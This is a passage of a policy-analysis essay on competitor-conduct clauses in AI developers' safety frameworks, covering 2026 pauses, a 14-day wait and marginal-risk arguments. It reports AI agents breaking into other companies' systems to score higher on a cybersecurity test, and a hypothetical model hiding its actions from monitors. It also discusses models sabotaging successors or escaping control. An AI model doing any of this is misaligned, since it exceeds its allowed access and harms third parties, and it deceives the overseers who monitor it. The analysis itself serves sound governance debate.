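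OpenAI's best models have probably reached High. That level requires only the equivalent of one strong engineer for each researcher, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. If OpenAI's models are nearly as useful to its own staff, they should meet the definition comfortably. They are less likely to have reached Critical, since even the upper end of METR's range for Anthropic is a threefold acceleration, well short of the fivefold acceleration that OpenAI gives as a sign of full automation.

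Google could have a harder time deciding whether it has reached its acceleration level, which depends on what counts as substantially faster than the past. If a developer's progress jumped in 2024 or 2025 because of reasoning training, the past already includes a period of unusually rapid improvement. Google would therefore have to choose a baseline first. It might already be over the threshold if it compares itself with a slow early period, but it might not be if it uses the last two years.

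## What would count as invoking a clause at this threshold

If Anthropic or OpenAI goes ahead with weak safeguards on AI that automates AI research, people will argue about whether the company has invoked its competitor-conduct clause. To settle that, they need a definition of "invoking" that excludes ordinary decisions to proceed.

A developer invokes a competitor-conduct clause if it relies on the clause to go ahead with less protection than its framework would otherwise require or recommend. The reason can be something a rival has already done or is about to do. A developer could rely on a clause in a private memo, but outsiders will usually see only its published reasons.

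The definition includes recommendations because Anthropic promises few safeguards at this threshold and recommends many. Anthropic would invoke its competitor-conduct provisions if it could not make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, went ahead anyway, and cited competitors that were close behind or careless. This would most likely appear in a Risk Report that relies on a marginal risk argument.

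General remarks about rivals do not count as invoking a clause. In November, Amodei called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That is an argument for continuing to develop AI, not for exempting a particular model from a safeguard. The argument would become part of an invocation if Anthropic used it to justify a model that fell short of the recommendations.

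### Four decisions that resemble an invocation

A company can rewrite its framework before it needs an exception. Anthropic did this in February 2026, partly because of rivals. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But Anthropic was changing the rule for all its future models rather than excusing one that had failed to meet it. A rewrite is arguably the bigger step, because it lasts and requires only a forecast of what rivals will do. It can also add requirements. Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). However, if a company already has a model that it knows will break the old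 rule, rewriting the rule that week and citing rivals would effectively invoke the clause.

A company can also decide that it has not crossed the threshold, in which case the extra safeguards do not apply and there are none to loosen. Anthropic took this position in its August Risk Report, while METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. If Anthropic was wrong, it made a measurement error, and critics should dispute its evidence. Competition may tempt a company to judge the evidence leniently, but doing so is different from invoking a competitor-conduct clause.

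A judgment that the safeguards are adequate is harder to classify, because OpenAI may count rivals' models as part of the baseline risk. Rivals made a difference only if OpenAI would not have approved the same safeguards had no other company had such a model. In that case, the rival's model has had the same effect as the loosening clause without OpenAI having to meet the clause's conditions, and it would be fair to ask OpenAI for the evidence the clause requires.

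Finally, a company can use a model internally without giving a reason. Outsiders cannot call this an invocation, since they do not know why the company went ahead. If OpenAI secretly relied on its loosening clause, it would break the clause, which requires a public acknowledgement. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks from automated research well beyond those of the models it has already analyzed. But the 30 days run from the determination, so a company that was slow to make one could use the model for much longer before explaining itself.

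### What OpenAI would have to loosen

At its High level for self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security controls. At the High level for cybersecurity, it also requires protections against misuse and, for large-scale internal deployment, against a model that pursues its own goals. The clause applies to each area separately, so a rival that automated its research recklessly would give OpenAI grounds to loosen only the security controls on its own model weights.

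OpenAI seems to have little reason to invoke the clause to relax its security. Doing so would let researchers work faster, but it would also make it easier for the rival whose conduct triggered the clause to steal the model. The clause would be much more valuable at the Critical level, if OpenAI could use it to lift its promised halt.

### Evidence about research inside other companies

A company can use a model to automate its research for months without releasing it. Suppose Sorrel, the invented company with no filters, starts using such a model in January and releases it in September, and outsiders finish testing it in October. If the model doubled the pace of Sorrel's research, Sorrel would have made 18 months' worth of normal progress before anyone outside could confirm what the model can do. If competitors could invoke a clause only after a release, they would invoke it very late, or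 never if Sorrel didn't release the model.

OpenAI's clause does not require a release, but OpenAI would still have to show that Sorrel's private model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI measures High self-improvement by the effect on its own researchers, who will never have used that model. It would have to guess how much the model would help them, or estimate how much it helps Sorrel's staff and assume the effect would be similar. Anthropic has the same difficulty, because it defines its threshold by its own researchers and past rate of progress.

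Rivals' safeguards are even harder to see, though companies disclose some information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has sections on unreleased models, review before internal deployment, and monitoring of internal use. But companies have a special reason for secrecy at this threshold, because details of how AI speeds up their research could help competitors do the same. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment kept such details from rivals as well as the public.

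This lack of evidence has opposite effects under the two frameworks. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place if it cannot "rigorously confirm" what Sorrel is doing, whereas Anthropic has no duty to wait if it cannot find out. OpenAI therefore has a reason to investigate a rival it wants to cite, while Anthropic could remain free to proceed by not investigating thoroughly.

An outside evaluator with access to several companies might be able to tell each of them whether the others had crossed a threshold and whether their protections were comparable, without revealing how anyone's research worked. METR said it was able to share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, despite the redactions. The companies would have to agree to such an arrangement and accept answers they could not check.

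### Leads of a few months

A company also loses more by waiting when research is automated. Suppose Larch, the invented company from earlier, is ahead of Sorrel by two months of normal progress, and AI has doubled the pace of Larch's research. Sorrel may still be working at the normal pace, or it may have doubled its pace too. The table shows Larch's position three months later, in months of normal progress.

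| | Sorrel at normal pace | Sorrel at double pace |
|---|---|---|
| Larch continues at double pace | 5 months ahead | 2 months ahead |
| Larch stops for three months | 1 month behind | 4 months behind |

In both columns, Larch loses six months of normal progress by stopping for three months. Without AI's help, it would have lost three. The loss could be larger than six months, because the table assumes a constant pace and a lead would compound if research kept accelerating. But Larch would have added those six months' worth of new capability without adequate protection, so the reason to stop grows along with the loss.

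If Larch had adopted Anthropic's commitment to delay while it is in the lead, its duty to delay would last at most two months if Sorrel were slow and at most one month if Sorrel were fast. Larch would therefore have the least time for safety work when Sorrel was moving fastest.

Larch might use its lead better by stopping only some of its work. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment "as needed", which seems to leave room for this. Larch could stop training a successor and put its current model to work on safety research. But it would still be running a model it could not show to be safe, and the danger begins with use inside the company.

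### A two-month lead over a careless rival

This case and the next two are fictional. In each, the model is better at AI research than human scientists and costs less, so it crosses both Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's Critical level.

Anthropic finishes such a model in March. Tests show that the model sometimes hides its actions from the systems that monitor it, and Anthropic's researchers expect a fix to take five months. Sorrel, which does not monitor its models at all, will have an equally strong model in May.

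Anthropic has a highly capable model, so it has to decide whether it has clear evidence that no competitor will "soon" develop one. In ordinary English, a model due in two months is due soon, and on that reading Anthropic does not have to delay at all. A more demanding reading is possible, because the commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead", and two months may be significant when research is moving at twice its usual speed. Anthropic would then have to wait, but only until the lead stopped being significant, which might happen in April and would certainly happen by May, still months before the fix was ready.

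Because Sorrel is careless, Anthropic does not have to match its competitors' safety either. If Anthropic went ahead in May because Sorrel had caught up, it would be invoking its own provisions, since it would be using a model that fell short of its own recommendations and giving a rival's progress as the reason. If it justified the decision by marginal risk, it could hardly call marginal risk a minor factor, so the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the Risk Report. Anthropic could also keep waiting.

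If OpenAI had built the model instead, it would have to halt in March, assuming it had not yet specified safeguards for Critical self-improvement. Sorrel's expected progress would not be enough to lift the halt, because the clause applies only once OpenAI has confirmed that "such a scenario has occurred". Sorrel finishes its model in May but tells nobody, and OpenAI finds convincing evidence in July. OpenAI would then have to meet the clause's other conditions before lifting the halt, so it would wait at least four months, compared with at most two for Anthropic.

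In practice, OpenAI could more easily specify its own Critical safeguards in April, find that it met them, and resume. It would not need to mention Sorrel, and this would not count as invoking a clause.

### Two level companies that cite each other

Suppose Larch is level with OpenAI and has copied OpenAI's clause. If the two companies measured safeguards on the same scale and knew everything about each other, they could not both use the clause, since each would have to be more protective than the other.

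Suppose OpenAI's and Larch's safeguards each deserve 80 points out of 100, but 20 of those points come from internal measures that the other company cannot see. Each sees 60 points at the other and lowers its own safeguards to 65. Each then sees 45 points at the other and lowers its own to 50. Both have now given up more than a third of their protection while believing that they have remained the more careful company.

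The requirement to "rigorously confirm" ought to prevent this. Failing to see a safeguard is different from confirming that it is missing, and if both companies respected the difference, neither would go ahead. Neither company could invoke the clause if both had halted at the Critical level, because neither would have gone ahead without safeguards. But if one resumed, the other could cite that to justify resuming too.

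Suppose instead that Larch is level with Anthropic and has copied Appendix A, they have no other close competitors, and neither can yet make a strong argument for safety. Neither has a lead to use up or a duty to match the other's safety, because that duty begins only when the other company can make a strong argument. Each may proceed because the other is also unprepared. Both would be invoking the clause, and each could truthfully cite the other in its Risk Report.

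Either of them could break the deadlock. If Larch built strong protections and published convincing evidence of them, Anthropic would have to delay until its own were at least as good. Larch would gain time on its main competitor by proving it was safe, a better incentive than any in OpenAI's clause. Anthropic seems to have hoped for something like this, since it writes that its commitments may help if other developers invest in "legible demonstrations" of safety. But the incentive disappears once a third company with a similar model refuses to show what it is doing.

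### A rival known only through rumor

Suppose an anonymous post claims that Sorrel has secretly automated its research and has no internal controls, and nobody can verify the claim. OpenAI could not use its loosening clause, because that clause requires rigorous confirmation. It might still let the rumor influence its ordinary judgment about whether its safeguards are sufficient, and it has set no standard of proof for that judgment.

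An anonymous post claiming that Sorrel is close to having a highly capable model could do more to free Anthropic from the duty to delay. Suppose Anthropic has such a model and initially sees a 10 percent chance that Sorrel is close, or odds of 1 to 9. If Anthropic thinks the post is three times as likely to appear if Sorrel is close as if it isn't, the odds rise to 3 to 9, or a 25 percent chance. Anthropic might reasonably have described 90 percent confidence in its lead as clear evidence, but it would be harder to say that of 75 percent, so the post might be enough to remove the duty.

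The timing matters because Anthropic uses different standards for starting and ending a delay. It needs clear evidence of a lead to start one, but must then continue until it "no longer" believes it has a significant lead. A company that is 75 percent sure it is ahead still believes it is ahead. Anthropic might therefore not have to wait at all if the post appeared the day before the delay was due to begin, but would have to keep waiting if it appeared the day after. Anthropic probably did not intend this, and its promise to use its best judgment under uncertainty gives it room to treat the two situations alike.

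### Whether Anthropic's commitments already apply

Anthropic's duty to delay when it is in the lead applies if it has a highly capable model or "will imminently develop" one. In November, the company declared its research automation threshold met because of what it expected from future models. It is unclear whether this declaration means a highly capable model is now imminent.

There is a good case that it does. Anthropic writes that the threshold is "intended to reflect" its definition of highly capable models, so if future models are the reason it has met the threshold, at least some of them ought to qualify as highly capable. It would also be odd to declare the threshold met because of models that were still far off. A stronger model does seem to have been close. On November 30 Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces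 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). However, nothing public connects that model with the finding.

Anthropic defines a model as highly capable if it concludes that this particular model crosses the threshold. It has not announced that any model does, and it concluded, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 does not. The threshold also sets no time limit on what Anthropic may "expect", whereas "imminently" plainly implies one. If Anthropic expects its next three models, spread over a year, to show that progress has doubled, it could have met the threshold today, but it would be hard to say whether the first model, the third, or only the series as a whole was highly capable. OpenAI avoids this problem by making forecasts about individual models. It requires extra safeguards during development for any model it has "forecasted to reach" the Critical level.

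The first reading seems better. If a doubling of progress could never make any model highly capable, Anthropic's duties to delay could apply only if it built a model that could replace all of its researchers. The acceleration route would then have no effect on Appendix A, and Anthropic is unlikely to have revised that route twice in 2026 if it did not matter. But Anthropic decides what its policy means, and it does not appear to have published an interpretation. As Zinner notes, Anthropic said in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it planned to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration.

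Even on the first reading, Anthropic probably did not have to delay anything in November. It would have had to delay only if it had clear evidence that neither OpenAI nor Google would soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor close to having one was safe. These companies reveal little about their internal research, so it would be surprising if Anthropic had either.

The label has a more immediate effect on outside scrutiny, because a heavily redacted Risk Report needs an external review if it covers highly capable models, and the next report is due by February 2027. Anthropic's plan for the research automation threshold also includes externally reviewed reports, but a footnote describes that plan as a summary of commitments made elsewhere in the policy. If Anthropic decided that none of its models was highly capable, it could argue that a heavily redacted report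 on its accelerating research needed no external review unless the Trust asked for one.

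## What developers did in the second half of 2026

No developer appears to have publicly relied on a competitor-conduct clause between July and early December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic held back training or releases without waiting for rivals to do the same, while Google kept releasing new models. But Anthropic has not yet published the kind of report in which it would be most likely to invoke such a clause.

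### OpenAI's pauses in the summer

Sam Altman said OpenAI had to pause its model training because its AI agents had broken into the systems of two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents did this on their own initiative to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In August, after its finding about Astra's cyber capability, OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

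On August 18, OpenAI described how this had affected its work. For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of tasks involving Astra. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work onto its newly secured systems first. It estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the monitors reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they could rule out a breach within 30 minutes.

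OpenAI did not make these delays conditional on competitors slowing down. The delays are weaker evidence of restraint than a purely voluntary pause would be, because OpenAI had to secure its own systems after the breach before it could safely continue, and its framework required it to hold back Astra.

### The September statements

On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but that the world also needed broader measures. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research toward AI that improves AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but that this did not make a great acceleration the right choice for the research community as a whole.

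That is close to the reasoning behind competitor-conduct clauses, because OpenAI is acting partly to avoid falling behind. Pachocki also thought the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defenses against other AI, but warned that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". Neither argument counts as invoking such a clause, because Pachocki did not use them to excuse a missing safeguard on any model. Pachocki believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

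Three days later, OpenAI's head of global affairs proposed such standards in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane called for mandatory national safety requirements for the few laboratories building the most capable systems. Meanwhile, OpenAI would work with other laboratories on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and press for compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop. Lehane also wanted governments to develop common ways to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, and wrote that developers should slow the growth of capabilities if they could not otherwise meet certain safety standards.

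Lehane promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, "as required per our preparedness framework". He did not mention that the same framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements when a rival is careless. That clause still applies, but OpenAI would find it more awkward to use after this promise.

Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He thought a 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) reports that Amodei changed his mind because AI was now helping to build better AI across the industry, including at Anthropic, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

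His plan had three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported it the same day. The evaluators now include METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to CyberScoop.

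In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. A company gives up little by endorsing a slower pace unless it then holds something back.

### Google's Gemini 4 models

Google described its safety work on Gemini 4 Argon on October 13. By the end of the month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had called another version, Gemini 4 Carbon, the new number one. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's large gain in ability to self-improvement on November 29.

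The remark could mean that Google has crossed its own acceleration threshold, but Google does not appear to have said whether it has. The remark may mean only that Gemini models did some of the work on their successors, which would fall short of a substantial acceleration.

Google also does not appear to have announced a delay like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The public evidence does not show that Google invoked a competitor-conduct clause for any of its releases or delayed them, but this evidence is thin because Google does not have to announce that a rival's conduct affected a decision.

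### Anthropic's measures of November 30

Amodei announced a longer list of measures in the second part of his essay, about three weeks after Anthropic declared the research automation threshold met. He described them as voluntary and unilateral first steps toward the law he wants Congress to pass.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset. Anthropic wants the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was not good enough.

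The six-week delay was to the start of training, not to a release, although CyberScoop's report conflates the two. The delayed model was therefore much further from completion than a delayed release would suggest. That makes it less likely to be the imminent model behind Anthropic's November finding, though Anthropic may have other strong internal models.

Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous uses. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while staff tested it further and strengthened monitoring and controls. Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale, according to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining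 to January*.

Constantin reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical employees from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards in recent months, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior leaders in capabilities research. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Appendix A probably did not require Anthropic to delay pretraining. A clear lead would have obliged the company to wait, but Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which suggests that Anthropic did not believe it had one. Anthropic therefore seems to have been free to start training in November and chose not to. This makes the delay a better example of restraint than the slowdown on Astra, which OpenAI's framework required. The pause in releases is closer to ordinary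 compliance, because Anthropic had found its own safeguards inadequate.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, but he did not treat China as a reason to avoid precautions. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable care. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise does not depend on what rivals do, though Anthropic alone would decide when it applies.

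### Fourteen days or sixty to ninety

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might get longer. He also proposed a waiting period required by law for the whole industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

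Larch, the invented company whose AI has cut the time for a new generation of models from 20 weeks to 10, shows how much the effects of the two periods could differ. If Larch cannot start on a new generation until it can use its latest model, a 14-day wait lengthens each generation to 12 weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens it to between 19 and 23 weeks, which roughly cancels the acceleration.

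Both figures overstate the effect, because Larch could keep working with its previous model during the wait. But the wait would matter more as research sped up, because each new model would still have to wait 14 days before it could start improving its successor. If Larch could produce a generation in four weeks, the wait would extend that to six.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. If developers kept up a 14-day wait throughout the acceleration, the delay would be about two weeks. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic's promise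 covers only models that advance the frontier, so the company could shrink the effect by deciding that a modest upgrade did not qualify. Lifland still thought the experiment was worthwhile, partly as practice.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, treats the shorter period as a sign of pressure from investors and from competition with other companies. Amodei defended it by saying that even 14 days would prevent a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

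Amodei thinks every developer should wait at least 60 days, but Anthropic will wait 14 while its rivals face no such rule. This difference is the closest Anthropic has recently come to invoking a competitor-conduct clause. Taurel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, interprets Anthropic's strategy partly in terms of its competition with other companies and the race with China, and notes that Amodei asked Congress to impose a similar slowdown on all his competitors. Still, the 14-day wait does not count as invoking a clause, because Anthropic's framework does not recommend 60 days and the wait adds a protection the company did not have before.

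### Classifying the record

| Act | Classification | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training after the Hugging Face breach | Delay despite competitors | Its own agents had caused the breach |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra | Delay despite competitors | Its framework required this |
| OpenAI proposes common standards | Neither | The proposals hold back no model |
| Google releases Gemini 4 models | Neither, on the public evidence | Google may count rivals' conduct without saying so |
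| Anthropic delays pretraining | Delay despite competitors | Other research continues |
| Anthropic pauses releases and limits internal use | Delay despite competitors | It had found its own safeguards wanting |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | Delay despite competitors | Much shorter than the wait it wants in law |
| Anthropic moves staff to safety and security | Neither | Slows capability work without holding back a model |

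Despite the delays, rivals may have influenced other decisions. Anthropic kept using AI to speed up its research after it declared the threshold met. If it did so because competitors were close behind, and without the strong safety argument its policy recommends, it was invoking the policy's provisions on competitors' conduct. Anthropic would normally explain its reasons in a Risk Report.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a new risk analysis since it declared the threshold met on November 10. It may still be within the policy's 30-day deadline for analyzing a much riskier internal model, which would fall on December 10 if the declaration triggered it.

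Anthropic could argue that the 30 days have not started, because it declared the threshold met without naming a model. The public might then have to wait for the next regular Risk Report, due by February 2027. The 30 days could start separately if Anthropic decided that the frontier model whose internal use it restricted posed much greater risks. The finding that Anthropic has not invoked a clause is therefore provisional, and the next report will provide better evidence than an essay by the chief executive.

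### Doubts about the delays

Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though this may be slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and use those improvements when pretraining begins. Amodei called the delay "very substantial". Both descriptions could be accurate, because Anthropic could lose several weeks relative to OpenAI or Google even if dangerous AI arrived only slightly later.

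The delay's value then depends mostly on what Anthropic does with the time. If 100 people work on safety and security for six weeks, they do more than 11 person-years of work, which could greatly improve the protection of the next model's weights. It would help much less with problems that need years of research, and Lifland believes alignment is one of them. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, because the American lead over China is far too short for a slowdown of many years.

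The timing has also attracted suspicion. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, points out that the essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The first essay had appeared while the company was preparing its offering. At the time, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. An online commenter quoted in 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on reactions to the November essay, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using public alarm to avoid competing with Google, open-source developers and China.

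A general slowdown could help whichever company is ahead. A company that slows down alone gets no such benefit, so the pretraining delay fits this theory less well than the call for legislation does. Investors also have reasons to dislike a late product. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offering price of $83 the week before the essay, and rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the day it appeared. One day's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, and it doesn't show why Anthropic chose it.

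Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying pretraining, because technical problems might have delayed it anyway. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious. The evaluators inside Anthropic may be able to check whether it was ready to start in November and publish the answer, if the company lets them.

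The pause in releases also does little to reduce the danger from automated research, which begins inside the company. Researchers, including some at Anthropic, have warned in recent months that self-improving AI could soon escape human control, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic's limits on the internal use of one frontier model address that danger more directly. It is unclear how strict those limits are, or whether they allow the model to help build its successor after the 14 days.

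## The marginal-risk argument for proceeding when rivals do

Anthropic may use its next Risk Report to justify its accelerating research partly by marginal risk. OpenAI's loosening clause rests on similar reasoning. The argument goes like this:

1. Rivals will build dangerous systems whatever this developer does.
2. Their systems already impose most of the risk.
3. If this developer holds back, it therefore removes only a little of the risk.
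4. By holding back, it loses the ability to do safety research and influence others.
5. So it does more good by proceeding.

A developer can proceed with strong safeguards or with weak ones. Anthropic uses the marginal-risk argument mainly against stopping, since it thinks a developer that paused alone would let careless rivals set the pace. Defending a loosening clause takes a further argument, because a developer can continue its work without weakening its safeguards.

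### Whether rivals would proceed anyway

In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic describes marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But those risks may be partly avoidable. If a company weakens its safeguards because it expects a rival to be careless, the rival has more reason to be careless, and the company's prediction becomes more likely to come true. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that a single defector could set off a rapid decline in protections as other companies lower theirs to keep up.

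A defender of the argument can reply that no single company's restraint would stop its rivals. This seems right about stopping altogether. OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August, and Google still released its Gemini 4 models in the autumn. The reply is less convincing about safeguards, because a company that would never stop might still copy a rival's monitoring system, or drop its own if the rival did.

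The reply is also hard to reconcile with the claim about influence. If Larch's good example would make Sorrel safer, a bad one would probably make Sorrel more dangerous. Larch cannot assume that its rivals' conduct is fixed when it counts the harm of loosening, and then assume that it can persuade them when it counts the benefits of staying in the race.

### Three developers with independent risks

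Suppose Larch, Sorrel and a third invented company, Alder, are all using AI to automate their research. Each has a 10 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe if its safeguards are weak and a 4 percent chance if they are strong. If the risks are independent and all three companies have weak safeguards, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 percent.

| Safeguards | Chance of a catastrophe |
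|---|---|
| All three weak | 27.1% |
| One strong, two weak | 22.2% |
| Two strong, one weak | 17.1% |
| All three strong | 11.5% |

If Larch alone loosens its safeguards, the overall risk of catastrophe rises by 4.9 percentage points when its rivals' safeguards are weak and by 5.5 points when they are strong. Larch's own risk of causing a catastrophe rises by 6 points in both cases, but this makes a difference only if neither rival causes one. The chance that neither does is 81 percent when their safeguards are weak and 92 percent when they are strong. Rivals' weak safeguards therefore reduce the risk added by Larch's loosening by only about an eighth, which does little to justify it.

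Larch's contribution is thus not necessarily small, even when rivals impose most of the risk. *Marginal risk is BS*, a LessWrong post, makes a related objection. There are only three to ten frontier developers, so on a simple view each accounts for a third to a tenth of the total risk. The post argues that dividing a chance of human extinction by three or ten would probably not make it acceptable.

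One commenter replied with a model in which each developer has an 80 percent chance of building an AI able to kill everyone. The outcome depends on the first such AI, which has a 10 percent chance of being safe. The chance of doom is 86.4 percent with two developers and 89.3 percent with three, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points. The post's author accepted that the simple division overstates each developer's contribution when the risks are this large, but said it is more accurate for smaller risks. The commenter agreed that a calculation like this leaves out the possibility of coordination.

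The argument is therefore strongest for a developer that believes its rivals are very likely to cause a catastrophe. In the three-company example, if Sorrel and Alder each had a 70 percent chance of causing one, Larch's loosening would add only about half a percentage point to the total risk. But a company that believed this would have a strong reason to put its effort into stopping its rivals.

The post compares AI companies to laboratories that make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Suppose poor security gives one laboratory a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, and its staff learn that a second laboratory is just as careless. Over a year, the chance of a pandemic is about 11 percent with one such laboratory and 21 percent with two, so the second laboratory's carelessness does not excuse the first's.

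Williams and colleagues note that people in biosecurity sometimes reason from marginal risk. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little danger. But those laboratories work under strict regulation, whereas AI companies largely choose their own safeguards.

### When an attacker needs only one model

The argument works better for misuse because the risks from different companies' models are substitutable, whereas those in the three-company example add up. An attacker needs only one capable model, so someone Larch turns away can use Sorrel's unfiltered chatbot if it is equally capable.

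Suppose attackers always choose the least protected model. They have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if any of the three companies has weak safeguards, and a 4 percent chance if none does. Larch then adds no risk by weakening its own safeguards when a rival's are already weak, but adds 6 percentage points when both rivals' are strong. Under these assumptions, a rival's carelessness does excuse Larch, at least if Larch could do nothing to change it.

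Even for misuse, this holds only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues name three:

- **Awareness.** The attacker has to know about the riskier model. A less informed attacker might simply use the most famous chatbot, and would benefit if its maker removed the filters.
- **Easy switching.** Moving to the riskier model has to be easy. It may not be if the attacker would have to run an open model on their own computers.
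- **No benefit from combining models.** If one model is better at planning and another at writing code, an attacker with both may do more harm than with either alone.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

### Which pattern fits automated research

The main danger from automated research arises separately inside each company. Sorrel's model could sabotage the training of its successor while Larch's model sabotages its own. No attacker chooses between them, and Sorrel's carelessness does not make Larch any safer, so the risks mostly add up. Williams and colleagues say that if one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double the risk. The danger could grow even faster if escaped models exchanged code and strategies.

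However, the risks are probably not fully independent. *Marginal risk is BS* notes in a footnote that developers build AI with similar technology. If the main uncertainty is whether a shared training method produces safe models, the companies may all succeed or all fail, and one more developer using the method would add little risk. But Larch decides for itself whether to monitor its models and restrict what they can do, and its failures in monitoring or restricting them are less likely to coincide with Sorrel's.

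Theft is more like misuse, since a thief needs to steal only one copy of a sufficiently capable model. The marginal-risk argument supports OpenAI's clause best here, because security controls are the only safeguards the clause could loosen at the High level for self-improvement.

Alternatively, the first company to automate its research might pull so far ahead that the others never catch up, in which case only the winner's safety would matter. If Larch, Sorrel and Alder are equally likely to be first, the risk is the average of their individual risks, which is 10 percent if all are weak and 8 percent if Larch alone is strong. Larch adds 2 percentage points by loosening, whatever its rivals do.

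| | Independent risks | Attacker picks the weakest model | Only the winner counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added risk if Larch loosens, rivals weak | 4.9 points | 0 | 2 points |
| Added risk if Larch loosens, rivals strong | 5.5 points | 6 points | 2 points |
| Total risk if Larch stops, rivals weak | 19% | 10% | 10% |
| Total risk if Larch proceeds with strong safeguards, rivals weak | 22.2% | 10% | 8% |

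If only the winner counts, Larch makes the world safer by staying in the race with strong safeguards, because it might win instead of a careless rival. This benefit disappears if Larch loosens its safeguards, since the risk returns to 10 percent. The benefit would also shrink if strong safeguards made Larch less likely to win, or if its presence led the others to take more risks.

Automated research seems to combine these patterns, but treating the companies' risks as independent is probably the best starting point, because each company can lose control of its own models before anyone has won the race.

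### Stopping, proceeding and loosening

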